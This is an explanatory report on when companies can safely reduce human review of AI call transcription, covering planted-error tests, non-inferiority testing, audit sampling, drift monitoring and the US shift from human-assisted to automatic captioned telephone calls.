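An insurer can plant errors in transcripts to estimate what share its reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software at many airports inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure their performance.

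The insurer could change one digit in each of 100 transcripts and count how many of the changes its reviewers find. If they find 70, the catch rate for that kind of error is 70%, give or take about nine percentage points. The test costs $200 at $2 a review.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. The online workers were much better at catching misspellings than errors that involved a rule, so an insurer that planted only misspellings would badly overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. It should also delete words and swap speakers, and its software must correct any planted errors the reviewer missed before the record takes effect.

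Putting the audio beside the text should help reviewers catch errors, because they can check a number in seconds. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations of an AI's answer reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check, and can increase it when they don't. The hospital study fits this, because transcriptionists normally edit with the dictation playing, but it didn't compare them with people who had only the text.

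The reviewer also needs to know which part of the recording to play. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked draft company reports, some of which contained one wrong figure. When it could look up one line of the original accounts, it caught about a third of the errors, and with nine lookups it caught them all. The test involved one AI model, not people, but it illustrates how a reviewer who can recognise any error may still miss most of them by looking in the wrong places.

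The insurer could therefore put a play button beside the policy number to start the recording where the number is spoken. If this raised the cost of a review to $3 and the catch rate to 90%, reviewing the 2,000 selected calls would cost $13,400 a day in total, $800 less than before.

Highlighting doubtful words is popular, but the evidence for it is weak. In Kuhn and colleagues' study, participants reduced the WER by 47% with no underlining, 48% when software underlined about 4% of the words and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. With the lighter underlining, people were more likely to fix the errors it marked but didn't fix more errors overall, perhaps because the marks drew attention away from other errors. Of the 16 people who commented on the feature, ten found it irritating and seven said they had started to ignore it.

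Highlighting uncertain words can even increase trust in the machine. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that gave wrong answers to half of them. People who saw the AI's uncertainty about individual words agreed with it more often than people who saw no uncertainty, but they were not reliably more accurate. One possible reason is that readers assume the unmarked words are correct. That would be dangerous in a transcript, since confidence scores miss about half of the wrong words and can't flag words that were left out.

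Limits on workload are sensible, but these studies don't show how many calls a person can review before she needs a break. *Transcribing Against Time* found that fatigue and familiarity with the topic strongly influenced how transcribers worked. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the requests piled up, which also suggests that fatigue matters. The insurer could find its own limit by planting errors throughout the day and seeing when the catch rate drops.

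Review time alone is a less reliable sign that a reviewer has made a mistake. In the greenhouse gas experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong.

An independent second transcript avoids automation bias because the person who makes it never sees the draft. At the insurer, a reviewer could listen to the clip and type only the policy number, and software could compare it with the recogniser's version. This resembles what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which includes asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists cognitive forcing among the methods that reduce over-reliance.

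People who decide before seeing advice can still change their minds for the worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something, saw advice that they believed came from an AI or another source, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. The insurer can prevent this by sending any disagreement between the reviewer and the machine to someone else instead of asking the first reviewer to reconsider.

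Two people who edit the same draft are much less independent. Beck, Eckman and colleagues warn that agreement between them may overstate quality, because the draft can mislead both in the same way. If a second editor caught 70% of the 84 errors that the first reviewer missed in the selected calls, she would save the insurer $2,940 a day but cost $4,000. She would be worth paying for on cancellations, where an error might cost $500.

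### What corrections teach the recogniser

A recogniser can be trained on its reviewers' corrections, but a corrected draft differs from a transcript typed from the recording, because reviewers usually change what is clearly wrong and leave the rest. If the recogniser writes "I want to cancel" when the customer said "I wanted to cancel", a reviewer may well leave it, and training will then treat the error as correct.

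Beck, Eckman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who labelled data from scratch made fairly random errors, while those who corrected a machine's labels left more systematic ones. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but a model can learn a systematic error as if it were a rule.

Scoring a recogniser against edited drafts also makes it look better than it is. The live captions had a WER of 9.3%, and the editors lowered it by about three percentage points. Scored against the edited captions, the recogniser would appear to have a WER of only about 3%. A company should therefore test its recogniser against transcripts that people typed without seeing its output.

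Exception review adds another distortion, because the recogniser is trained only on the calls that the rule selects. The insurer's 2,000 selected calls are the ones with the lowest confidence scores, such as calls from noisy streets. Training on them may make the recogniser better at noisy calls. But if it consistently transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" for customers from one region and gives those calls high scores, nobody corrects them and the mistake continues.

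If the insurer treated the 8,000 unreviewed transcripts as correct to get more training data, it would be training the recogniser on 204 consequential errors a day. These are the 120 in the unreviewed transcripts and the 84 that reviewers missed in the reviewed ones. The 120 would mostly be errors the recogniser was already confident about.

A better remedy is to have people also transcribe a random sample of the unselected calls. If they transcribed 100 of the 8,000 each day, each would represent 80 calls, so in principle it should count 80 times as much in training as a selected call, but weights that large would let a few odd calls dominate. Only 1.5% of the unselected calls contain a consequential error, so a day's sample would include one or two such calls, and the insurer would need about a month to collect 40.

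## What evidence justifies removing the reviewer, and what replaces review?

A company can justify removing reviewers by showing, on enough randomly chosen calls, that the software alone isn't much worse than the process it would replace. The company then has to keep auditing a sample of calls, because the software, the callers and the company's products will all change.

### Comparing the software with the current process

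The invented insurer wants to stop reviewing the 8,000 calls a day with the highest confidence scores. About 1.5% of those transcripts contain a consequential error, so without reviewers about 120 faulty transcripts a day would go uncorrected. Whether that is too many depends partly on how many get past reviewers now.

If reviewers catch 70% of the 120 errors, 36 remain. If they also introduce an error into 1% of the correct transcripts, they add about 79, for a total of about 115. Removing the reviewers would then add only about five errors a day and save $16,000. But if the reviewers never introduced errors, removing them would raise the number from 36 to 120. The insurer can't tell which is true unless it measures its reviewers' mistakes as carefully as the software's.

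Under the cost rule, the insurer should stop reviewing these calls either way, because 84 extra errors at $50 each cost far less than $16,000. But the rule includes only the costs the insurer has thought to count, and customers may bear others, so many companies will also want to know whether their records would get worse.

To find out, the insurer can save both the software's draft and the reviewed version of the same calls. Someone else then listens to each recording and marks both versions without knowing which is which. Contact Center Pipeline similarly recommends scoring AI and employees on the same rubric. Using the same calls matters because a process that happened to get more noisy calls would look worse than it is. A voicebot and an employee can't both answer the same call, so to compare them, the insurer would have to assign calls at random and use more calls.

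### Non-inferiority tests

The insurer only needs to show that the software isn't worse than the current process by more than a small amount, called the margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. They often use it when they expect a new treatment to be about as effective as the old one but to have some other advantage, such as a lower dose.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) summarises one such trial, which gave children with pneumonia a lower dose of an antibiotic. The researchers would accept the lower dose if they could rule out that it was worse by 8 percentage points or more. The results differed by 0.1 points, and the confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably consistent with the data, ran from −3.8 to +3.9. The lower dose met the researchers' standard because 3.9 is below 8.

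Suppose the insurer compares 2,000 calls and sets a margin of one percentage point. The software's draft is wrong on 30 calls and the reviewed version on 29, because reviewers fixed 21 drafts and introduced errors into 20 that were correct. The software's error rate is therefore 0.05 points higher, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.7. The software passes because the upper end of the interval is below one point. With a margin of half a point it would fail, and the insurer would need a larger test. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many calls.

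The insurer therefore has to choose the margin before it sees the results. A manager who knows that the interval ends at 0.7 can decide that 0.8 is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to prove that the data didn't influence the choice. It also advises against picking a margin just because a trial of practical size could meet it.

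One way to choose a margin is to measure how much people differ. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does this for software that detects seizures in newborns and uses the smallest of the limits it calculates from the differences between experts. The insurer could have several reviewers check the same calls and measure how much their error rates differ. It should also convert the margin into errors, since one percentage point of 8,000 calls a day is 80 errors a day.

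*CrownGen* (2025) compared dental crowns designed with AI help and by hand for the same 26 cases, scoring each crown from 1 to 3. Trials of dental restorations commonly allow differences of 10 to 15 percentage points, but *CrownGen* used a stricter margin of 5 points, or 0.1 on its scale, because the earlier trials weren't directly comparable.

The process without reviewers can pass and still be worse than the one it replaces. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes an example of a drug that passes despite being demonstrably worse than the existing one, because the whole interval lies between zero and the margin. For the insurer, an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 points would pass and would also be good evidence that removing reviewers makes the records worse.

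Careless measurement also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass because, as the European Medicines Agency warns, it makes the two options look more alike than they are. If the insurer's judges read transcripts without playing the recordings and found only half of the errors, a real difference of two points would look like one point. A tester trying to show that one option is better has a reason to be careful, because careless measurement tends to hide the improvement.

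### Why unedited drafts are weak evidence

A company already knows what share of drafts its reviewers accept without changes, so it is tempting to use that number instead of running a test. If reviewers change only the errors they notice, the share is:

accepted unedited = 1 − p × c

Here p is the share of drafts with an error and c is the catch rate. The insurer's 4% error rate and 70% catch rate give 97.2%. Software with errors in 28% of its drafts would get the same 97.2% if reviewers caught only 10% of them. The percentage can also rise because reviewers get tired and catch fewer errors, which would make the software look ready to run unattended.

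Doctors have accepted drafts with serious mistakes. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The experiment was a simulation, so some doctors may have taken less care than with real patients.

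Reviewers can also reject or rewrite accurate drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare workers in New York used 19% of the AI's drafts. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions, which may have improved the tone or length as much as the accuracy.

For a similar reason, a lack of complaints is weak evidence. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that Ontario's Auditor General found inaccurate and invented content in notes from province-approved AI systems. Officials replied that doctors must review the notes and that nobody had reported harm to a patient. But a patient may never see the note, and the owner of policy 4759 may not know that his insurer has cancelled it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before concluding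 anything from a count of zero.

### How many calls to audit

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen calls and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact 95% upper limit as the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. If 300 calls contain no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free calls, which would cost the insurer $6,000 to audit.

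Even software that is good enough can easily fail to get through 3,000 calls without an error. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of doing so. The insurer could allow one error, but it would then need to check about 4,700 calls to show the same thing. It should choose the rule before the audit starts, because extending the audit whenever an error turns up makes it more likely that inadequate software will pass.

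Most audits will find some errors. If the insurer audits 400 of its unreviewed calls and finds six errors, its best estimate of the error rate is 1.5%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 3.2%. At 8,000 calls a day, that is about 50 to 250 errors a day. Auditing four times as many calls would make the interval about half as wide, so finding 24 errors in 1,600 calls would narrow it to about 1.0% to 2.2%.

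Reviewing a call is worth the cost when the chance of an error is above 4%. Even the top of the interval is below that, so the $800 audit of 400 calls is enough to show that reviewing these calls as a group costs more than it saves. An audit of that size isn't enough for cancellations, where an error might cost $500 and the threshold is 0.4%. Even if it found no errors in 400 cancellations, it would only put the error rate below about 0.75%. To put the rate below 0.4%, the insurer would need to audit 750 cancellations and find no errors.

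### Checking each group of callers

An average error rate can hide a group of customers whose calls the software transcribes badly. If 90% of the insurer's unreviewed calls are in English with a rate of 1% and 10% are in Spanish with a rate of 6%, the overall rate is 1.5%. The insurer should still review the Spanish calls, because 6% is above its threshold.

A random audit may include too few calls from a small group to find this out. The rule of three also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If Scottish callers make 2% of the calls, 3,000 clean audits will include about 60 of theirs, so their error rate could still be as high as 5%. The insurer can instead audit a fixed number of calls, such as 300, for each language, accent and call type it is worried about. When it calculates the overall error rate, it has to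 weight each group by its share of real calls.

The Irish Courts Service tried to cover accents this way before it piloted a transcription system. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that staff checked more than 30,000 words from courthouses across the country and found 585 errors, or about 2%. Poor audio caused more trouble than regional accents, which suggests an insurer should also sample mobile calls and bad lines separately. The courts still tell users to check transcripts against the original audio, and use the system only to help people search recordings.

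### Why repeated tests produce false passes

An insurer that keeps testing its software until it passes will probably get a pass eventually. Suppose the insurer wants to show an error rate below 1% and requires 300 calls with no errors. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the software has a 5% chance of passing. But if the insurer tests a new batch every month and removes its reviewers after the first pass, the chance of a false pass within a year is about 45%.

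It can avoid this by deciding in advance how many tests it will run and making each one stricter. If it plans 12 tests, requiring about 550 clean calls in each would keep the total risk below 5%. It could also add each new batch to the old ones instead of discarding those that failed, as long as it uses limits designed for repeated checks.

Developers create a similar problem when they test software on the same calls they used to adjust it. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), which tests software that reviews scientific papers, avoids this. It developed its method on 380 papers, fixed the method and the judging rules, and then tested the method once on 271 new papers. The judges didn't know which system had written each review. The insurer could likewise choose its confidence cutoff using January's calls and test it on February's.

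### Monitoring after the reviewers leave

Suppose the insurer stops reviewing the 8,000 calls and audits 50 of them a day, or 350 a week. At an error rate of 1.5%, auditors will find about five errors in a typical week. The insurer raises an alarm if they find 11 or more. Even if the error rate hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger the alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year.

If the error rate doubles to 3%, the expected number rises to 10.5, so there is about an even chance that the insurer notices in the first week and a 14% chance that it still hasn't noticed after three. Meanwhile, the doubled rate causes 840 extra errors a week, which cost $42,000.

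Larger samples detect the change sooner. In the table, each alarm level gives a false alarm in about 2% of weeks.

| Calls audited per day | Cost per week | Errors per week that raise an alarm | Chance of noticing a doubled error rate in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $700 | 11 | 48% |
| 100 | $1,400 | 18 | 78% |
| 200 | $2,800 | 31 | 97% |

Auditing 200 calls a day instead of 50 would detect a doubling of the error rate about a week earlier on average, which saves around $44,000 each time. It costs $2,100 more per week, so it pays for itself only if the error rate doubles at least once every 21 weeks or so, which seems frequent. A cheaper plan is to audit 50 calls a day in ordinary weeks and 200 a day for the first few weeks after any known change, such as a software update.

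Small changes are much harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 1.5% to 2%, auditing 50 calls a day has about a 10% chance of raising an alarm in any given week, and even auditing 200 a day has about a 31% chance. But if a fault raised the rate to 20%, auditors checking 50 calls a day would probably find their eleventh error on the second day, so the insurer should act as soon as the count reaches 11 instead of waiting for the end of the week.

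These figures assume that auditors find every error. If they catch only 70%, as the insurer's reviewers do, the chance of noticing a doubling in the first week falls from 48% to about 12%. Auditors should therefore listen to the recording, and the insurer should plant errors to test them too. Software that judges transcripts can cover more calls, but *MOSS* (2026) warns that a vendor may change the underlying model without notice, so the software needs monitoring too.

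When an alarm goes off, the insurer could immediately audit another 400 recent calls for $800. If it finds about six errors, the alarm was probably a fluke. If it finds 12 or more, it has good reason to bring reviewers back, at least for the call types causing the errors.

### What makes accuracy change

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's accuracy after a company starts using it. Vendor updates are a common cause. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) found that IBM's speech recognition service was 7% less accurate on recordings of spoken digits in March 2021 than a year earlier. The recordings hadn't changed, so the service must have. A drop like this matters a lot when customers read out policy numbers.

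Updates can also improve accuracy, and an insurer that refused them all would miss such improvements. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) ran the same recordings of people who stutter through archived versions of Apple's speech recogniser. The word error rate fell from 29.5% with the 2017 version to 19.9% with the 2022 version.

An update can disrupt exception review even if the transcripts stay the same. *HAPI* (2022) tracked commercial services from 2020 to 2022 and found that average confidence scores for spoken commands fell notably in Google's service and mostly rose in Microsoft's. If the insurer sends every call below a fixed score to a reviewer, an update that raises all the scores will reduce the number of calls reviewed, and more errors will be missed even though the recogniser is no worse.

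The language models that summarise calls can also change. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), 59% of the combinations of instructions and models became less accurate after an update. Even updates that improved overall accuracy nearly always introduced errors in answers that had been right. One update raised accuracy on a task by 7.7% but made 1.8% of the previously correct answers wrong. The models tested are now obsolete, but a company should still check its most important call types separately after an update, even if average accuracy improves.

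The insurer can detect vendor updates by running a fixed set of recordings, with known correct transcripts, through the software every day. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar system for customer-service assistants that repeats its full set of tests daily, so it detects new failures within 24 hours. Daily testing costs little, and because the recordings stay the same, any change in the results must come from the software or its settings.

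But fixed recordings can't reveal changes in the calls. If the insurer launches a product called "Kestrel Cover", the recogniser may not have been trained on the name. If it buys a company with many customers in Glasgow, the mix of accents among its callers will change suddenly. Only an audit of current calls can measure these effects, so the insurer needs both the audit and the fixed recordings.

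Planned updates are easier to handle because the insurer can shadow-run the new version before switching to it. *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods* recommends shadow-running updates to food-safety software and logging which version was active. If the vendor updates without warning, the insurer could ask for a contract that fixes the version or requires notice.

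### Drift and rollback at Anthropic

Detailed public accounts of drift in call transcription are hard to find, but Anthropic has published two accounts of faults in its Claude models. They show that faults can be hard to notice even at a company that tests far more than most insurers do. One of them, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

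On August 5, a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change on August 29 made these errors much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, they affected 16% of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, so different users had different problems at different times.

Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its practice of releasing changes to a small group first detected the decline. At first, an audit of 50 responses a day would have included about one affected response every two or three days, and not every affected response was noticeably bad. Anthropic initially found user reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, but they eventually led it to investigate. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company now runs quality tests continuously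 on its live systems.

Anthropic still had similar trouble the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code that the company reversed or fixed after 34, 15 and 4 days. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had seemed harmless in several weeks of testing. Anthropic removed it after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company now plans to release risky changes more gradually and leave more time for problems to appear.

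Both accounts come from the company responsible, and they concern programming rather than transcription. Still, an insurer should probably expect its customers to notice some faults before its tests detect them.

### Recordings and corrections from customers

The insurer can audit transcripts only if it keeps the recordings, which also help it fix past errors. If it discovers in June that the recogniser has been dropping the word "not", it can transcribe the old calls again with a better version, find when the problem began and correct the records. If it has deleted the audio, the faulty transcript may be the only evidence left of what was said.

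For The Record (2026), which sells recording systems to courts, lets users correct a transcript but not change the audio, and logs every correction. An insurer could do the same. Some users of medical transcription software seem less prepared. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* lists limited monitoring for drift and unclear policies on audio among the field's weaknesses. Keeping recordings also creates privacy risks, so the insurer has to decide how long it needs them.

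Customers can correct some mistakes themselves if the company tells them what it has recorded. The text message that gives policyholders a day to object to a cancellation is one example. The insurer should send it to the contact details already on file, because the caller may not own the policy that the software is about to cancel.

Many people ignore such messages, so silence doesn't prove that a record is right. Customers also need a person who can fix the mistake. According to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), from January 2027 companies will have to let Californians speak to a human agent within 15 minutes of asking or schedule a call within one business day.

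### Returning to full review

Companies often withdraw customer-service AI. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a 2026 survey in which 74% of companies said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent. The figure was 81% among those that considered their safeguards fully mature. Sinch, which commissioned the survey and sells communications software, thinks these companies notice failures sooner. They may also use more agents and so have more to roll back.

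Going back to human review takes a lot of people. If a review takes five minutes and a reviewer works seven hours a day, the insurer needs about 119 reviewers to check all 10,000 daily calls and 24 to check 2,000. Auditing 50 calls a day takes about four hours, so one person could do it. If the insurer kept only that person, it could not return to full review within a week, even with a written plan to do so.

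In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new voicebot. It reversed the decision the next month, before it had finished cutting staff, as Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports. The bank had claimed that the bot reduced the number of calls, but the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. In HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank says it should have assessed more thoroughly which jobs it needed.

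Former reviewers may also lose the skill. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (Pachtrachai, Pornpichitsuwan et al., 2026) mentions deskilling as a known risk of automation, but there is little direct evidence on how quickly people who check transcripts get worse at it. Experience in other work suggests that lost expertise can be hard to replace. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after AI tools for quality control fell short. In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% said their organisation had cut a job mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Of these, 40% cited knowledge that AI couldn't replace.

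The insurer can preserve the skill by rotating 30 employees through the daily audit instead of assigning it all to one person. It could also test its plan once a quarter by returning every cancellation to human review for a day, with some planted errors, and measuring how long customers wait and what share of the errors people catch. If the queue grows all day or the catch rate has fallen from 70% to 40%, the insurer needs to train or hire reviewers before it removes any more. It should also have a way to hold cancellations overnight, because a fault might affect thousands of calls before enough reviewers could start work.

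## What happened when captioned telephone calls in the US moved from people to software?

Many people with hearing loss in the United States use a telephone service that shows them live captions of what the other person is saying. Until 2020, a person helped produce every caption, but by December 2023 software was captioning 85% of call minutes by itself. Laboratory tests had suggested that software was faster and more accurate. But the government set no maximum error rate, and until 2024 it paid companies the same for automatic captions as for captions made with human help, which cost much more to produce.

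### How captioned calls work

A user of captioned calls talks as on any call, listens with whatever hearing she has and reads the captions on a special phone, a computer or a smartphone. Private companies provide the captions. A fund overseen by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, pays them by the minute with money from phone companies, according to the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024). The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025) budgeted $787 million for captioned calls in the year to June 2026, enough for between 500 and 750 million minutes at that year's rates.

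Users need a caption only during the conversation, and if they read something odd, they can ask the other person to repeat it. Most users also hear part of the call, so they can catch some errors themselves. An insurer's transcript has no such check and could be used later to cancel a policy, so its errors may do more lasting damage. The case is still useful to insurers because the FCC publishes test results, costs and the share of minutes that software handles, which companies rarely publish for their own calls.

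Before 2020, a communications assistant (CA) worked on every captioned call. Usually the assistant listened to the other person and repeated their words into a speech recogniser, which turned the assistant's speech into text. The industry calls this revoicing. It gives the recogniser one practised voice instead of a stranger's on a bad line. But the captions always lag, because the assistant has to hear the words before repeating them, and errors can occur when the assistant mishears the other person or the recogniser transcribes the assistant incorrectly.

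Automation therefore meant removing the person between the caller and a recogniser that was already in use. The FCC allowed companies to do this in 2018. It argued that recognisers had become accurate enough to be a viable alternative, and were faster and more private, since no stranger has to listen to the call. It was also worried about money, and in a proposal from the same period, *IP CTS Modernization and Reform*, it aimed to control what it called the programme's "exponential growth".

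### The ClearCaptions approval

In September 2020, ClearCaptions, which already used human assistants to caption calls, asked the FCC for permission to caption some calls with software alone. The FCC agreed in April 2021. Its decision, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2021), describes in unusual detail how a company planned to withdraw people from transcription. Many other FCC documents on these services have the same title.

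ClearCaptions proposed to begin with overflow calls, sending a call to the software instead of a queue when every assistant was busy. It expected the software to connect in under two seconds. The company would use software for a larger share of calls as it became more comfortable with the quality, and it told the FCC that it might eventually stop using assistants.

Overflow calls were a sensible place to start using software. Those users would otherwise have waited for captions, so even mediocre software could have been an improvement. The next step, giving software calls that an available assistant could have captioned, is justified only if the software is about as good as the assistant.

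The plan also differed from exception review in that ClearCaptions chose calls for the software based on whether an assistant was free, not on how hard the call would be to transcribe. A caller with a strong accent on a noisy line would get software if he rang at a busy time. Emergency calls followed the same rule, but would go to the front of the queue if the software failed while every assistant was busy.

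The FCC granted a conditional certification for up to two years, so that it could see how the service worked in practice. ClearCaptions had to:

- report complaints every quarter
- identify the calls and minutes that software had handled alone
- report waiting times separately for software and assistants
- tell the FCC about changes to the service, including new suppliers.

The FCC could also ask for more test results and make unannounced visits.

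These conditions don't include checking a sample of real calls for errors, and the FCC's privacy rules would have made such an audit difficult. The rules forbid companies to keep the content of a call after it ends, so nobody can replay calls later and compare them with the captions. This protects users, who may have been talking to a doctor or a bank, but it means most of the evidence on accuracy has to come from test calls.

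Complaints can't fill this gap, because a user who reads "fifty" when the caller said "fifteen" may never find out.

### What the tests found

The FCC had results from its National Test Lab, which the research organisation MITRE runs, and from Cositics, a consultancy that ClearCaptions had hired. Cositics counted "vital details", words that change the meaning of a sentence if they are lost or replaced.

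| Test | Measure | ClearCaptions' software | Services with assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Test Lab | Median WER, by type of call | 3.5% to 14.8% | 8.9% to 19.5% |
| National Test Lab | Median delay, by type of call | 2.8 to 6.1 seconds | 5.2 to 17.8 seconds |
| Cositics | Average vital details missing | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Cositics | Average vital details changed | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| Cositics | Overall accuracy | 98.3% | 97.5% |
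| Cositics | Average delay | 4 seconds | Just over 5 seconds |

The software did better on every measure. In a conversation, the delays matter as much as the errors. If captions arrive 17.8 seconds late, the other person may have asked a question and started to wonder whether anyone is there.

The ranges in the laboratory's results overlap because some test calls were harder than others. The software's WER on its worst type of call was higher than the assisted services' WER on their best, but that doesn't mean assistants would have been more accurate on the same call.

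Cositics' results address a weakness of WER, which counts a lost "um" and a lost "not" equally. The software changed or lost about three vital details on average, compared with just over five for assisted services. Most of the software's advantage came from losing fewer words, perhaps because assistants sometimes fall behind and skip a phrase. Its advantage on changed words was less clear. About nine in ten of its vital errors were wrong words, which can be harder for a reader to spot than gaps.

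ClearCaptions also ran its own comparison. It wrote ten call scripts and tested each one 30 times with its software and 30 times with its assistants, for 600 test calls. The scripts covered personal calls, business calls and automated phone menus, with four accents and some static or background noise. The software had the higher average accuracy on nine of the ten scripts, and its results varied less. ClearCaptions calculated a 74% chance that a given call would be more accurate with software than with an assistant.

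This design is good in some ways, because the software and the assistants were tested on the same material, and the 30 repetitions show how much assistants differ. But the company chose the scripts and designed them to resemble only "more than 80%" of its users' calls. The rest could include the calls that software handles worst.

These results also don't show that people who review transcripts are worse than software. The assistants had to listen and speak while keeping up with a live conversation that they couldn't pause or rewind. A reviewer at an insurer can replay a policy number. The medical transcriptionists who removed 94% of the errors from dictated notes worked under conditions much closer to the reviewer's.

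### Objections to the testing

A coalition of consumer groups and accessibility researchers objected to the FCC judging accuracy by WER alone and wanted it to consider which kinds of errors and omissions affect users. The FCC replied that Cositics had used a different method and reached the same conclusion. That reasonably answers the narrow objection to relying on WER alone, although ClearCaptions had paid for the Cositics test.

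The groups also said that the FCC should set minimum standards for all captions, however they were produced, before it approved software. The existing rules required a verbatim transcript and "competent" spelling and grammar, but they set no maximum error rate. They did set a numerical limit on waits for an assistant, requiring companies to answer 85% of calls within ten seconds.

The FCC had no maximum word error rate, so it compared ClearCaptions with the companies it had already approved. One of these, Clarity, had a median word error rate of 35.9% on its worst type of test call, and a company can easily look acceptable beside that. The consumer groups eventually said they wouldn't oppose applicants whose quality was similar to that of companies already certified, because turning them away would do little for users. They were probably right about that, but the first few approvals had in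 effect become the standard.

Scripted tests may also make software seem more accurate than it is on real calls, as audiobook recordings did for Whisper. Assistants would find real calls harder too, but they may be better than software at using context to understand a confused caller. In its later order, the FCC acknowledges research suggesting that recognisers transcribe some groups' voices less accurately, and that assistants may improve the captions on a substantial share of calls.

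The groups then asked the FCC to make ClearCaptions say when, and on what evidence, it would move more calls to software. The FCC refused. It had already decided in 2018 that software was an adequate alternative to assistants, and it had since approved companies that planned to employ no assistants at all. It also declined to require ClearCaptions to let users choose between software and an assistant, a choice that only one of the three companies already approved for automatic captions offered.

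ClearCaptions said it would consider software at least equal to assistants if the chance of a better experience on each call was above 50%. In its own tests, software already had a 74% chance of better accuracy, so this criterion was unlikely to slow its move to software.

The criterion also ignores how much better or worse each call gets. Suppose software makes two fewer errors than an assistant on 60 calls out of 100 and ten more errors on the other 40. The software passes because most calls improve, but it avoids 120 errors and adds 400, so the average call has 2.8 more errors. A non-inferiority test on the average number of errors could catch this, and a separate test for each type of caller could show which types were getting worse captions.

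### From 15% to 85%

Software took over quickly once most companies had introduced it. The FCC gives these figures for the whole industry:

| Period | Share of minutes captioned by software alone |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 15% |
| 2022 | 43.5% |
| 2023 | 74.6% |
| December 2023 | 85% |
| 2024, as companies projected | 84.5% |

The projection for 2024 is slightly below the figure for December 2023, so companies seem to have expected the share to level off. They may have thought that in the remaining 15% of minutes, users insisted on an assistant or software did badly. The FCC's 2025 and 2026 orders on rates and budgets don't give a newer figure, and the share could have moved in either direction since.

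By 2024, no company used assistants on every call. Some companies still let users choose to have one, but others made that choice themselves.

The best evidence on what users wanted comes from comparing companies that let users choose between assistants and software with companies that decided for them. In December 2023, assistants captioned a substantially larger share of minutes at the companies that let users choose. So at least some users at the other companies were probably getting software when they would have picked a person. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who prefer assistants may have signed up with the companies that offered them. The FCC says that users increasingly picked software when they had the choice.

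Users' choices are also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Users can see that automatic captions appear sooner, but they often can't hear the call well enough to tell whether the captions are right. Some may also choose software because they don't want a stranger listening. These are good reasons to let people choose, but a company shouldn't use their choices to measure error rates.

### One price for two services

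From July 2021, the fund paid $1.30 for every captioned minute, whether or not an assistant had worked on it. In 2023, automatic captions cost companies an average of about $0.60 a minute and assisted ones $1.04. A company therefore kept about $0.70 on an automatic minute and $0.26 on an assisted one.

A hypothetical company with a million minutes a month and these average costs would have $260,000 left after expenses if assistants worked on every call, and $634,000 if it moved 85% of the minutes to software. It would make the extra money even if the captions got somewhat worse, as long as its users stayed.

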